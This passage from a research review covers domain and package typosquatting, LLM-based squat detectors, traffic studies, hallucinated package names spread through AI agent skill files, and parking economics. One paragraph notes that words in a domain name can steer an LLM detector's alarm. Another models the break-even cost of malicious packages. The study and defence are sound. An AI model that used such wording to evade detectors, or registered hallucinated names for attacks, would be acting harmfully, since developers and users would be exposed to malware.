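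Malware on infected machines used some combosquats to contact its operators, so these domains did not need human visitors. Several common malware families used domains containing the names of Google, Adobe or WordPress. Many of the 65 domains from the espionage reports had the same purpose, and the 65 used up to 12 brands, most often Google and Yahoo. Kintis and colleagues could only guess at the reason, but a plausible one is that an analyst scanning a list of connections will overlook a name that looks like a routine Google service.

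### Reading a name and typing one

A typosquat catches people who know the right address but mistype it, so the squatter can simply wait for visitors. Nobody types "-login" by accident, so the owner of a combosquat has to bring people to it by email, text message, advertisement or social media. Victims see the brand spelled correctly and find the added word plausible. Language models also tend to produce combosquats when they make up a phantom domain for a known company, and readers are no better able to spot the error there than victims of a squatter are.

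Training people to look for misspellings does nothing against combosquats, because they spell the brand correctly. The padlock doesn't help either, since squatters get certificates too. Companies also use such names themselves. PayPal advertised its prepaid cards on paypal-prepaid.com, and Kintis and colleagues argue that this teaches customers to trust any address with the brand in it. They recommend that companies put new products on a page or subdomain of the main site. Users are safer opening the company's site from a bookmark than judging the link.

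Filters based on edit distance fail for a similar reason. Example-login.com is six insertions away from example.com, so a filter that allows one or two edits misses it, and one that allows six would match almost every short name. Searching for the brand inside the name works better, but it requires a list of brands and produces false matches for names like Cisco, which also appears in "Francisco".

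### Detectors built on language models

A language model can recognise sanfrancisco as a city, along with many brands that no researcher put on a list. *PhishReplicant* (Koide, Fukushi and colleagues, 2023) had already used language models because phishers were combining several squatting techniques in one name to evade detectors built for known patterns. DomainLynx uses a general-purpose chat model with several checks around it.

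The system collects newly seen names from certificate logs, passive DNS and zone files. It converts each name into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its spelling and meaning, and finds the closest match among 100,000 popular domains. It then sends the names to the model in batches of 100, with the matches as a reference, and prompts it to identify the squatting names, their techniques and their targets. Each batch also contains four planted names with obvious answers. The system reruns the batch if the model gets any of these wrong, or reports a name that wasn't in the batch or a target that doesn't exist.

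Chiba and colleagues tested their detection system on 1,649 known squatting domains. With Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, it caught 94.7% of them, including 96.2% of the 706 combosquats. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, caught only 30.7% of the combosquats on its own and 81.4% as part of the full system. Today's models are much stronger and would probably score higher. But the test set contained no legitimate domains, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

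The live test gives better evidence about false alarms. In January 2024 the system checked 2.1 million new names in a day and a half, for $57.50, and flagged 34,359 of them. Combosquats made up 68% of the flagged names, and 27.8% of the flagged names were also flagged by at least one scanner on VirusTotal. The researchers reviewed all the flagged names more than a month later and found no clear case of a legitimate public service. Most of the names have therefore not been shown to be either malicious or legitimate.

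Chiba and colleagues report a 2.45-fold improvement over a conventional rule-based method, which flagged 13,989 names. However, the rules covered only the 1,000 most popular sites. DomainLynx flagged 4,930 names targeting those sites, about a third as many as the rules did, and its advantage came from covering thousands of smaller brands.

Squatters can also choose words to influence a detection model. *ClaimMirage* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026) found that words inside a domain name can make a model more or less likely to raise an alarm, depending on the model and the prompt.

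A detector cannot determine a domain's owner from its name alone. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, asked four Claude and Gemini models whether given domains belonged to one of 36 brands. Without tools, the models recognised at most about a quarter of the domains that the brands owned. Their F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false matches and is 1 for a perfect result, was at most 0.37. With access to registration records, it rose to between 0.77 and 0.87. Some of that gain came from the study's design, because Mashood and Nabeel had used the same kind of records to decide which domains the brands owned. Even so, a stronger model would still need to look up the owner, since an attacker and a brand can choose exactly the same words.

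### Brands and registrars

Brand owners do buy combosquats. Benjamin and colleagues studied 370 brands and found 36,027 lookalikes of them at eleven registrars that specialise in protecting brands. About 14,400 of these lookalikes were combosquats at the four largest registrars. That is roughly 40 per brand, compared with the 80,000 names that adding a single word makes possible.

Because registrars see every name before it is registered, Kintis and colleagues proposed that they question buyers whose chosen name contains a well-known brand. Benjamin and colleagues tested whether registrars do this by registering five such names. One large registrar noticed that the first contained WhatsApp's name and asked for more details. A second registrar sold them the same name, then asked within three days for proof of a connection to WhatsApp. The researchers registered the other four without trouble.

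## Measurements of the traffic that wrong names receive

Researchers find out which wrong names people reach either by searching a network's logs for people who correct a typing error or by registering wrong names and seeing who visits.

### Typing errors in browsing logs

Khan, Huo and colleagues, in *Every Second Counts* (2015), recognised typing errors by checking whether people went to the real site a few seconds after landing on a misspelling of it. People who mistype usually do this, unlike people who meant to visit a site with a similar name.

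The researchers first picked out requests that suggested a person had typed an address, namely visits to a site's front page and lookups of names that don't exist. They then paired names that were one edit apart and that the same user seemed to have requested within 33 seconds. This produced 61,274 pairs from 36.7 million names. For each pair they calculated a conditional probability, the share of visits to the first name that led to a visit to the second. Visits to nhl.com, a hockey league's site, led to the football league's nfl.com 0.08% of the time, while visits to eba.com led to ebay.com 90% of the time.

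To choose a cutoff, the researchers inspected 20 pairs by hand from each of ten probability bands. Accuracy fell sharply in the bands below 20%, so they counted every pair above that as a typo, and about 86.5% of those were genuine. Unlike a scan, this method also finds mistyped names that nobody has registered. However, it measures what visitors intended, not whether a name's owner meant to exploit the typo. Eba.com, for example, appears to belong to a site unrelated to eBay.

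The data consisted of 436 days of web requests and 219 days of failed lookups from a large public university in the United States, and a month of web traffic from a technology company with branches on several continents. People at the two places made almost entirely different mistakes. Of the 5,722 pairs of registered names in the company's log, only 300 also appeared in the university's.

Most typos were for the 100,000 most popular sites, but 15% were for sites outside the top million. The 2014 scan by Szurdi and colleagues did not establish whether lookalikes of obscure sites receive many visits. They evidently receive some, but not many. The university's users made 40,400 visits to 11,100 squatted names, fewer than four per name.

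### Squatted pages compared with error pages

People who mistype an address lose time whether or not a squatter owns the wrong name, so Khan and colleagues defined the harm as the difference between what happened at squatted names and what would have happened without the squatter. They measured how long the user took to reach the right site and the share of visits after which the user never reached it.

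| Who held the mistyped name | Names | Visits | Average delay | Visits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brand, or someone acting for it | 2,400 | 40,700 | 2.87 s | 3.3% |
| Somebody else | 11,100 | 40,400 | 9.58 s | 16.8% |
| Nobody, so the browser showed an error | 20,900 | 67,400 | 10.38 s | 11.5% |

Khan and colleagues state in their abstract that a squatted page delays the typical user 1.3 seconds longer than an error page, and later work has repeated the figure. Their detailed results contradict it, so it should be disregarded. Users recovered from a squatted page 0.8 seconds faster than from an error page, which over 40,400 visits comes to the nine hours saved that Khan and colleagues calculate.

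If brands had owned all the squatted names and forwarded the visitors, users would have saved 75 hours. That is about four seconds for every 24 hours of browsing, based on a rough estimate of the university's web use.

The loss of visits is larger. Legitimate sites lost about 5 percentage points more of their mistyped traffic to squatted names than to error pages (16.8% versus 11.5%), and each lost visit may be a lost customer.

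Khan and colleagues conclude that many typosquatters speed up the correction of a mistyped address, and they question whether harsh penalties are necessary. The conclusion is plausible because about 95% of the people who got from a squatted page to the right site did so by retyping the address, so a page of irrelevant advertisements seems to have alerted them about as well as an error message would. The researchers also advise site owners not to buy misspellings out of fear of squatters, since doing so mainly protects visitors from their own mistakes.

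However, the method can't detect the most harmful pages, because the researchers would have discarded a phishing page that kept more than four in five of its visitors as an unrelated site that fell below the 20% threshold. They ignored corrections made after 33 seconds, so no measured delay could be longer than that. They also left out malware and stolen passwords because earlier work had found little of either. VirusTotal and Google's Safe Browsing listed only a few dozen of the 11,100 squatted names, but Infoblox's later visits from home connections suggest that such lists can miss a lot.

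The comparison with error pages rests on the university alone, because the company's log omitted names that don't exist. The university's log of failed lookups didn't identify individual users, so the researchers kept an unregistered typo only if its target was unpopular enough that the next visitor was probably the same person. The squatted names had no such limit and could include misspellings of the most popular sites, which people may correct faster. But browsers look up addresses while the user is still typing, so some unregistered names that seemed to be corrected quickly were never mistakes. These biases work in opposite directions, and either could be larger than 0.8 seconds. The safest conclusion is that a page of advertisements and an error page delay the user by about the same time.

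### Misdirected email

A mistyped email address can do more damage, because the message is sent before the sender notices the mistake. In *Email Typosquatting* (2017), Szurdi and Christin measured how much mail goes astray. They registered 76 domains, mostly misspellings of the names of large email and internet providers, and accepted mail to any address on those domains from June 2016 to January 2017. They never advertised the domains or sent mail from them.

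The study looked for three mistakes. A sender can mistype the recipient's domain. People can mistype their own address when they sign up for a service, which then sends its email to the wrong address. Or they can mistype the name of the outgoing mail server in their email program, so that everything they send goes to the squatter until they notice.

Mail arrived at a rate of almost 119 million messages a year, enough to crash the servers at times. Nearly all of it was spam, which the researchers removed in five steps:

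1. They dropped messages with inconsistent headers, such as those claiming to come from the researchers' own domains.
2. They ran SpamAssassin, a standard filter, and dropped anything with a ZIP or RAR attachment.
3. If a sender had sent spam to any of the 76 domains, they dropped all of that sender's mail, along with messages that used the same set of words as known spam.
4. They set aside newsletters and other automatic messages, which usually meant that someone had signed up with a mistyped address.
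5. They dropped messages whose sender, recipient or text recurred too often, since a real typo should be rare.

About 7,260 messages a year passed all five filtering steps. The researchers read 103 messages to check the filter and lowered the estimate to 6,041, or about one in 20,000 of the messages received. Mistyped server settings added between 415 and 5,970 a year. That range is wide because the fifth step can't distinguish spam from many messages sent by one person through the wrong server. An earlier white paper reported 120,000 misdirected emails in six months but did not state whether spam had been removed. These results suggest that such a count is of little use without that information.

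Of the 27 domains that imitated ordinary email providers, two received more than half of the real mail and twelve received 99%. The domains that received the most mail imitated the largest providers and contained an error that was hard to see. The messages the researchers read included receipts, visa documents and medical records. One misspelled address had appeared in online job advertisements and kept receiving CVs.

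To estimate how much mail other squatters receive, Szurdi and Christin fitted a regression to 25 of their own domains, which imitated five providers. It predicted the volume of mail from the provider's popularity, how visible the error was and how close the wrong key was to the right one. For 1,211 misspellings of the same providers registered by other people, it gave about 260,000 messages a year. But the researchers hadn't been able to get any misspellings of popular providers that dropped a letter or swapped two, which turned out to be the most common mistakes. They corrected for this with web traffic figures, which raised the estimate to 846,219, with a 95% interval from 58,460 to 4,039,500. The study therefore shows that these squatters probably receive at least tens of thousands of messages a year, but the interval is too wide to give a more precise figure. Any study that registers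 misspellings has the same sampling problem, because the names still for sale are the ones that squatters didn't want.

Squatters who receive mail do not necessarily use it. In June 2017 the researchers sent bait messages, with decoy passwords and documents, to 7,269 suspected squatting domains that accepted mail. Recipients appear to have opened 15 of the nearly 30,000 messages. Someone in Venezuela viewed a fake tax document for 28 seconds, and someone in Poland tried to log in to a decoy account. Many squatters may not have known that their servers accepted mail. Since then, however, Infoblox has reported criminals using a misspelling of Gmail's domain for fraud.

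### Mistakes in published links

A typing error in a published link misdirects everyone who clicks on it. *Hyperlink Hijacking* (2024; abstract in Schneier on Security's *Exploiting Mistyped URLs*, 2024) found live links to more than 572,000 .com domains that nobody had ever registered. The researchers call these "phantom domains", though they come from publishers' errors and not from language models. The Conversation's article about the study, *We analysed the entire web and found a cybersecurity threat*, describes a typical case in which a programmer misspells an address in a site's code.

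The researchers registered 51 of the domains and a control domain. Any new domain gets some visits from automated programs, so only traffic above the control's level suggests that people are following the links. 88% of the domains got more traffic than the control, and the busiest got ten times as much. These are ratios to a single control, so if the control got only a few visits, even the busiest domain's traffic could be small.

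### Packages that reported their own installation

In 2016 Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, uploaded harmless packages with misspelled names to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code* counts 214 names, 166 of them generated by a program using edit distance. When somebody installed one, its code sent Tschacher basic facts about the machine, including whether the user had administrator rights, and then printed a warning that this was probably the wrong package.

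Over about two months he received reports from more than 17,000 internet addresses: 15,221 for PyPI, 1,631 for RubyGems and 525 for npm. Edge (2016) reports these figures in *Typosquatting in package repositories*, along with the finding that 43% of the installations ran with administrator rights, which would have given a real attacker control of the whole machine. The code ran more than 45,000 times, according to *How a college student tricked 17k coders into running his sketchy script* (2016), a reposted news report.

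These numbers are unusually good because they count times the code ran rather than downloads. They still don't show how many people were involved, since a whole office can share one address and one laptop can use several. Around a tenth of the addresses that Tschacher could trace to a host name were in Amazon's cloud, where many of the installers were probably automated build systems. Edge suggests that the difference between registries may reflect how popular each one was or how its users work.

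The package also searched the user's command history, where it could, for other nonexistent packages the user had tried to install. Many of these were names of modules that come with Python, names of well-known tools that aren't distributed as Python packages, or shortened forms of real package names, rather than misspellings. Tschacher registered some of them for the second phase, with good success. Programmers were already guessing plausible package names and trying to install them years before language models began to do the same.

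### What a download count includes

Most later experiments have relied on the download counts that registries publish, which are less informative. Security scanners and mirrors (servers that keep a full copy of a registry) download every new package. *SpellBound* (2020), a study of misspelled package names, points out that the totals on npm and PyPI include these automatic downloads. It also found that most packages on both registries got fewer than 350 downloads a week, so automatic downloads can be a large part of a small package's total.

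PyPI's logs record the program that made each download, so researchers can exclude some automated downloads. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), which tested whether popularity signals raise downloads, excluded known bots and mirrors such as Bandersnatch, PyPI's official mirroring tool. It called the remaining downloads human. But a build server or an AI agent that runs pip may look exactly like a person running pip, so its count of human downloads still includes automated installations.

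Download counts can also be deliberately inflated. Swierzy et al. (2025), in *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?*, mention a ready-made tool for doing this on npm. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, an article for the security company Aikido, Durnas warns users not to treat downloads as evidence of safety, citing a malicious npm package with a plausible name that was still getting 233 downloads a week.

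### The empty huggingface-cli package

Bar Lanyado, who had documented the hallucinated-package attack in 2023, later tested whether anyone would install such a package. Language models kept telling users to install huggingface-cli, a Python package that didn't exist. He uploaded an empty package under that name and, as a control, another with a nonsense name that only scanners and mirrors would have a reason to download. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (March 2024) reports more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads of huggingface-cli in three months. Lanyado also found the wrong installation command in the instructions for an Alibaba research project.

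Scanners and mirrors can't plausibly account for 30,000 downloads of a single small package, but the exact figure is less certain. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives more than 15,000 downloads for December 2023 to March 2024, and the text of Lanyado's post doesn't give the control's download count.

The experiment shows that a name which models recommend can attract heavy traffic, but not how much of that traffic the models caused. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has a command-line tool called huggingface-cli, but users get it by installing a package with a different name. Anyone who knew the command could have guessed the package name without help from a model, as Tschacher's subjects did with other tools. Others may have copied the install command from instructions like Alibaba's, and a build server that follows such instructions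 may install the package again on every run. The control corrects for scanners and mirrors, but not for guessed names, copied commands or repeated installations.

### React-codeshift and the unclaimed commands

*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by Aikido researcher Charlie Eriksen, describes a clearer case of a name that came from a model. On 14 January 2026, Eriksen registered react-codeshift on npm, a name that blends two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen traced the name to a single change to a public code repository in October 2025, which added 47 "skills" written by a language model. Skills are text files with instructions for AI agents, and two of these contained instructions to run react-codeshift with npx, an npm command that fetches a package and runs it in one step. By January, copying had spread this one hallucination to 237 repositories.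 About 100 of these were direct copies that kept the original file path, and one user had pasted the file into more than 30 projects.

React-codeshift had about 74 downloads on the first day, in line with the 60 to 100 that Eriksen expects from mirrors and scanners for any new package. This automatic traffic normally stops after the first day, but the package had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 downloads on the next five days, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the skill files. That is a reasonable guess, but npm download counts don't show whether an agent, a person or a late scanner was responsible. Even if agents made all twelve downloads, 237 repositories produced little more than two installations a day.

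*npx Confusion*, also by Eriksen, reports much more traffic. It covers 128 npm names that appeared in documentation or code as commands to run, although nobody had ever published them. Aikido registered 14 of them in July 2025 and most of the rest in January 2026, and counted 121,539 downloads in seven months. Three names accounted for 79% of the downloads. All three were close to the names of real, widely used tools whose packages had longer or different names.

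Such a total can also include many automatic downloads. Eriksen gives separate counts for 14 names, which add up to 108,161 downloads. The other 114 names share the remaining 13,378, or about 117 each, barely more than the automatic downloads from a single release. The busiest day, with 4,236 downloads, was 16 January 2026, in the month when Aikido published most of the new packages. Publishing fifty new packages in a day would by itself bring 3,000 to 5,000 automatic downloads, so that peak may be weak evidence of real use.

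Eriksen's two experiments and Lanyado's suggest that traffic depends less on how many files contain a wrong name than on how many people already use the tool it seems to belong to. Like huggingface-cli, the busiest names in Eriksen's larger set resembled the name of a popular tool. React-codeshift, which a model made up by combining two names, got almost no traffic. But react-codeshift is only one invented name, observed for six days, and agents now install far more packages on their own than they did when Lanyado ran his test, so the pattern could change. For phantom domains, the main figures from Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, count invented names and later registrations, not visitors.

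### Consent and side effects

The studies that revealed the most about visitors also intruded on them the most. Khan and colleagues used logs with scrambled user addresses, and the university's ethics board decided that the work wasn't research on human subjects. Szurdi and Christin got approval from two ethics boards and promised to surrender any domain to a trademark owner who asked. Their software removed personal details such as card numbers from messages before storage, and they encrypted the messages and kept the key on a separate device.

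Tschacher ran code on thousands of strangers' computers without their consent. PyPI's operators, who were in contact with him during the experiment, tolerated it but asked him to remove the part that read users' command histories. Edge wondered how American prosecutors would have treated the same work. Lanyado and Eriksen avoided the problem by publishing empty packages, so they can't say who installed them.

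When a researcher registers a wrong name, even with an empty package, users no longer see the error that might have led somebody to correct the instructions. The wrong command stays in use, which may have helped huggingface-cli reach 30,000 downloads. Similarly, mail to an unregistered domain bounces back to the sender, but the servers that Szurdi and Christin ran accepted it and never replied. However, an attacker can't use a name that a researcher holds.

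Researchers' uploads also make the evidence about attackers harder to interpret. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of hallucinated package names, doesn't infer intent from registrations because researchers and defenders reserve names too. Some uploads come from people seeking bug bounties, which companies pay for reported flaws. According to OpenSourceMalware, which tracks attacks on package registries, these people were responsible for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to OSV, a public vulnerability database, between October 2024 and January 2025.

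## Estimates of what squatting earns and costs

A squatter can afford to keep thousands of names only if someone pays for the visitors they attract, and on the web that is usually an advertiser. Google and the domain-parking companies don't publish what misspelled domains earn, so researchers have estimated it from the advertisements, traffic rankings and company accounts.

### How a parked domain earns money

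Vissers, Joosen and Nikiforakis (2015), in *Parking Sensors*, followed the payments behind eight million parked domains. With the registration fees added, the sequence is as follows:

1. The owner pays a registrar for the name, and the registrar passes the wholesale fee on to the registry.
2. The owner changes the domain's settings so that visitors reach a parking service.
3. When somebody arrives, the parking service builds a page around the words in the name, and an advertising platform such as Google supplies the advertisements. A visitor to cheapgas.com should see offers of cheap gas.
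4. If the visitor clicks on an advertisement, the advertiser pays the platform.
5. The platform keeps part of the money and pays the parking service, which takes its own share and pays the owner.

The registrar and the registry collect their fees even if nobody visits, but everyone else's income depends on visitors clicking. Google's *Parked domain site* describes parked pages where the visitor had to click twice, first on a suggested search and then on an advertisement in the results.

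Most squatters earned money from pay-per-click advertisements in 2010. Of the typo domains that Moore and Edelman could classify, 80% showed these advertisements, and 57% showed advertisements from Google. Yahoo, the next largest platform, supplied 21%.

### Paying for customers who were already coming

One of these domains was a misspelling of Expedia's address. The top advertisement on the page was for Expedia, and the ones below were for Expedia's competitors Orbitz and CheapTickets. Expedia had paid Google to advertise on sites with relevant content, and Google's software had classified the misspelled site as relevant. Whenever somebody mistyped the address and clicked on the top link, Expedia paid for a visitor who was already trying to reach it.

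If Expedia had refused to advertise on parked domains, the page would have shown ads only for its competitors. Moore and Edelman found 263 popular sites that faced the same choice. Of the typo domains targeting these sites, 36% carried an ad for the real site. For the pizza chain Papa John's, the share was 90%.

Brands can also lose money to typosquatters through affiliate commissions. Moore and Edelman confirmed 2,697 typo domains that forwarded visitors through affiliate programmes, often to the shop the visitors were looking for. The shop then paid a commission, 2% or more at the computer maker Dell, on a sale it would probably have made anyway.

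Other squatters sent visitors to a competitor of the site they had meant to visit. The crawl found 4,879 such typo domains, which led to 75 competing sites. The betting site bet365 received links from 367 misspellings of its competitors' names. That doesn't prove bet365 registered them, since an affiliate who was paid for each new customer would have had the same motive.

### Who collects the money

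Each Google advertisement link contained a code identifying the partner that Google would pay. Moore and Edelman could read the code on 39,238 typo domains, 74% of those with Google advertisements. They found 1,250 codes, but five appeared on 63% of these domains, and one was on 13,542.

Many of the common codes belonged to companies such as GoDaddy and Sedo, which park domains for other people, so the five codes don't represent five squatters. Most of this income passed through a handful of Google's partners, so Google could have cut it off by acting against them.

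Later studies found similar concentration. Vissers and colleagues found 60% of their eight million parked domains at three parking services. According to the Internet Society's account of a seven-month crawl by Agten and colleagues, four companies hosted about half of the abusive typo domains, and three of the four had links to the parking business.

Ownership is harder to trace. Vissers and colleagues could read the registration records of 1,582 parked domains. These belonged to 910 owners, 142 of whom held half of the domains. Ownership is probably much more concentrated than this, because someone with 50,000 of the eight million domains would appear in the sample only about ten times. Infoblox has since described one owner with nearly 3,000 lookalikes and another with about 80,000 domains.

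### Advertising prices and the number of typos

Moore and Edelman also asked why squatters target some sites far more than others. They first tested whether names that are hard to spell attract more typo domains, using double letters and "ie" or "ei" pairs as signs of difficulty, and found no effect. They then tested whether squatters follow the advertising money, using 1,075 popular sites that Alexa had listed in one or more of 15 categories. Their regression had this form:

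typo domains of a site = constant + effect of its popularity + effect of its number of category listings + effect of its category + error

A shopping site attracted 143 more typo domains than an equally popular science site, a large difference given that the average site had about 280.

To measure ad prices, the researchers took the ten most frequent keywords on the sites in each category and looked up Google's estimates of the lowest and highest price per click. Each category's price index was the average of its median low price and median high price. Categories with a higher index had more typo domains.

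Moore and Edelman interpret this as evidence that high advertising prices encourage squatting. The direction is plausible, but their comparison rests on 15 points and they report no slope, so it can't predict how many more names squatters would register if prices rose by a dollar. Shops also differ from science sites in other ways, such as being more likely to pay affiliate commissions, which would attract squatters even if clicks were cheap. Moore and Edelman also didn't control for name length, although longer names have more possible misspellings.

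### The $497 million estimate

The best-known estimate of typosquatting revenue, by Moore and Edelman, is that Google earned $497 million a year from misspellings of the 100,000 most popular sites. They explain their method in *Estimating Visitors and Advertising Costs of Typo Domains*, a web appendix to their paper.

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors to a site's typo domains, as a share of its own visitors | 0.7% | Alexa's traffic estimates for the 50 most popular .com sites, February 2010 |
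| Visitors to all typo domains per day | 68.2 million | the same 0.7% applied to the top 100,000 sites |
| Share of visits that earn Google money | 57% | the share of classified typo domains with Google advertisements |
| Google's revenue per visit | 3.5 cents | an analyst's estimate of Google's revenue per search |

Multiplying 68.2 million by 57%, by 3.5 cents and by 365 days gives $497 million.

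Alexa's estimate of 8.9 million daily visitors to typos of the 50 most popular sites is the only part of the total based on measurements, and it makes up 13%. The rest is extrapolated by assuming that the 0.7% also holds for 99,950 less popular sites, most of whose misspellings had too little traffic for Alexa to rank.

The 0.7% average is also questionable because it gives each of the 50 sites equal weight, so one outlier can raise it a lot. By Alexa's figures, typo traffic for the Korean portal Naver was 7.1% of the site's own, perhaps because some of the "typos" were sites that people meant to visit. Pooling the visitors to all the sites instead gives 0.41%, which would reduce the estimate to about $290 million.

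The 57% is a share of domains, not visits, and the busiest typo domains may have earned money in other ways. The 3.5 cents figure is based on the assumption that a visit to a parked page is worth as much as a search on Google. Moore and Edelman thought a visit might be worth more, because a parked page offers little to click on except advertisements. They also thought the true cost to advertisers could be double their estimate or more.

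Browsing logs suggest that many visitors never clicked. In the university traffic that Khan and colleagues studied, roughly four out of five visits to squatted names ended with the user retyping the address, though their method favoured names whose visitors corrected themselves. However, the 3.5 cents is not far from what a parking company has reported more recently. Team Internet's *Financial Year ("FY") 2025 Trading Update and progress on Strategic Review* (2026) gives its 2024 revenue as $69 per thousand impressions, or 6.9 cents each, although that includes much traffic unrelated to typing errors.

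Moore calls the calculation a "back-of-the-envelope estimate" in *Measuring Typosquatting Perpetrators and Funders*, a 2010 post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper. Advertisers probably spent some hundreds of millions of dollars a year on typo domains. Google would have passed part of that on to its partners, so the figure is neither Google's profit nor the squatters' income. Edelman was co-counsel in a lawsuit against Google over advertisements on typo domains, as he and Moore disclosed in the paper.

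### Google's withdrawal from parked domains

Moore and Edelman argued that advertising platforms could prevent typosquatting with less effort than anyone else, since a search engine that can suggest the correct spelling of a query can also recognise a misspelled trademark. Google said at the time that trademark owners should complain to the registrants. It closed its own parking service in 2012 but kept supplying ads to other companies' parked pages. Vissers and colleagues sampled 3,000 parked domains and found that about 90% loaded Google's advertising code.

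Google withdrew ads from parked domains in stages. In October 2024 it began to exclude these domains by default for new advertisers. Existing advertisers were due to follow in March 2025, but PPC Land's *Google quietly kills parked domain ads from Search Partner Network* (2026) reports that Google postponed the start to May. According to Domain Name Wire's *2025 in review* (2025), Google moved existing advertisers in batches. The first batch had little effect, but the last, in September, cut parking income to "pennies on the dollar". From 10 February 2026, advertisers could no longer appear on parked domains at all, according to Google's *Search Partner Network (SPN) Announcements*.

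Team Internet's accounts show that its search business, which includes parking, took in $537.1 million in 2024 and $222.0 million in 2025. Most of the drop came from income per visit, which halved, while visits fell by 19%, from 6.8 billion to 5.5 billion. In the first half of 2026 the business took in $48 million, down from $132 million a year earlier, according to Domain Name Wire (2026).

Sedo's figures are harder to interpret. Domain Name Wire's review reports that Sedo's revenue fell by 66% in the third quarter of 2025, but the site's *IONOS reports earnings, provides update on Sedo sale* (2026) puts revenue for the whole year at €291.5 million, only 7% less than in 2024. Both can be right only if revenue in the other three quarters rose by about €30 million in total, so the 66% may refer to parking alone.

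These losses don't measure typosquatters' income. Much of the parking revenue came from arbitrage, in which a company buys cheap traffic elsewhere and sends it to pages with more valuable advertisements. Registrars and hosting companies also earned money from unused domains and error pages.

Owners who lost their Google income could still sell their traffic through zero-click parking, in which advertisers bid for each visitor. According to Infoblox, the parking company Above.com advertises a case in which this raised an owner's revenue by 188% within a few months. This is marketing, but it shows what parking companies were offering their customers.

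The new buyers are harder to identify than Google was, because the last broker in a chain of resales may have no contract with the parking company. Lloyd, Cheadle and colleagues (2026), in *ICANN Examines Parked Domains and Zero-Click Redirection*, found potential for harm in only 5.5% of a random sample. That figure is a better guide to parked domains in general than Infoblox's 90%, which covers only the lookalike portfolios Infoblox singled out. Google's withdrawal made squatting less profitable but pushed some owners towards buyers who treat visitors worse.

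### When a lookalike name pays for itself

A simple rule connects the traffic studies with these prices. For any squatted name:

profit = arrivals × payoff per arrival − registration cost − cost of finding the name

A program can find misspellings to park at almost no cost. Squatters could once test a name's traffic and return it for a refund, a practice called domain tasting. The main figures to estimate are the yearly fee and the income per visit. Team Internet's registration business earned an average of $12.64 per domain per year in 2025, a reasonable stand-in for what an owner pays. Its search business kept about 18% of revenue as gross profit, so the calculation below assumes that the owner receives 80%. It also treats each impression as one visit.

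| Revenue per 1,000 visits | Basis | Visits a year needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $69 | Team Internet, 2024 | 229 |
| $34 | Team Internet, 2025 | 465 |
| $3.45 | illustrative: five cents for each dollar earned in 2024 | 4,580 |

In 2024 a misspelled domain needed less than one visit a day to cover its fee. In the last row it needs about 13 a day. Moore and Edelman's traffic estimate for the 3,264 sites they studied averages 24 visitors a day for each of 938,000 typo domains. But traffic is very uneven, as it was for Szurdi and Christin's email domains, so a typical typo domain probably gets far fewer.

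At the lowest price, many less-visited misspellings would lose money, giving their owners a reason to let them expire. Some owners would keep them anyway, hoping to sell, since one sale at $500 (an illustrative price) would cover about 40 years of fees. A count of typo domains before and after September 2025 would be a better test of whether advertising money drives squatting than the comparison of 15 categories.

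The same rule applies to combosquats, but their costs also include attracting visitors. A phishing page can cover that expense because one stolen bank login may be worth more than thousands of advertising clicks.

### The same rule for a malicious package

Registering a package name is free, and a squatter's package can collect installations only until the registry removes it. Its total installations therefore equal installations per day multiplied by days online.

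Tschacher's experiment provides a measured installation rate. His 214 harmless packages sent reports from 17,377 internet addresses in about two months, an average of 81 addresses per package, or roughly 1.35 per package per day. The other inputs here are invented for illustration: the package stays online for two days, each installation is worth $2 to the attacker on average, and writing the malicious code costs $100 once.

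Each name then brings in 1.35 × 2 × $2 = $5.40, and the attacker breaks even after 19 names. If the registry removes each package after one day instead of two, the attacker needs about twice as many names, which are free but take effort to upload. If each name cost $12.64, as a domain does, the same attack would lose money on every name.

This difference explains why package squatters can publish names that hardly anyone will install. A domain owner has to decide each year whether a name earns enough to justify its renewal fee, while a package squatter can try hundreds of guesses and profit from the few that work. However, a batch of similar packages uploaded at once from one new account is easier to notice, which may shorten the time that all of them stay online.

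Hallucinated package names are also free to register. The squatter only has to query a language model for names and check which ones don't exist.

### Income that outsiders can't observe

Even for advertising, the agreed division of the money is a poor guide to who received it. In *Understanding the Dark Side of Domain Parking*, Alrwais, Yuan and colleagues (2014) parked their own domains with the major services, sent automated visitors to those domains, and bought traffic and advertising from the same companies. When one of their visitors reached one of their advertisements, they could compare what had happened with what each company reported.

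They confirmed over a thousand such chains and used their features to search 24 million others collected over five and a half months. Some services faked clicks, hid real clicks from the domain owner to avoid sharing the payment, or sent advertisers visitors unrelated to what they had paid for. For some services, this illicit revenue approached 40% of the total. The 2016 survey *The Landscape of Domain Name Typosquatting* overstates this figure as "more than 40%".

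Income from theft is even harder to estimate. Moore and Edelman could trace advertising money because Google's links identified the account to be paid, but no comparable record shows who bought a stolen password or for how much. Szurdi and Christin sent out decoy passwords and saw only one login attempt, which is too little data for an estimate.

For packages, Tschacher counted installations but had no reason to measure what each one would earn an attacker. The $2 per installation in the example could be too high or too low by a factor of a hundred, because a developer's laptop may hold nothing worth selling, or the keys to a company's servers or a cryptocurrency wallet. If the average were two cents, the attacker would need about 1,900 names to recover the $100, and if it were $200, one name would be enough.

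## What happened when domain rules, prices and enforcement changed

A squatter keeps a lookalike domain as long as its visitors bring in more money than it costs. Google cut the income when it withdrew its advertisements from parked pages. Courts, registries and ICANN can raise the cost by charging more for names, asking buyers for identification or taking names away. They have tried all of these since 1999, and most of the changes have known dates, so researchers can compare squatting before and after them.

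The comparison can mislead if it covers only one domain ending or registrar. When bad registrations fall there, squatters may have given up or may be buying similar names elsewhere. Researchers can tell which only by counting registrations in the places squatters could have moved to, and few studies do this.

### Arbitration and lawsuits

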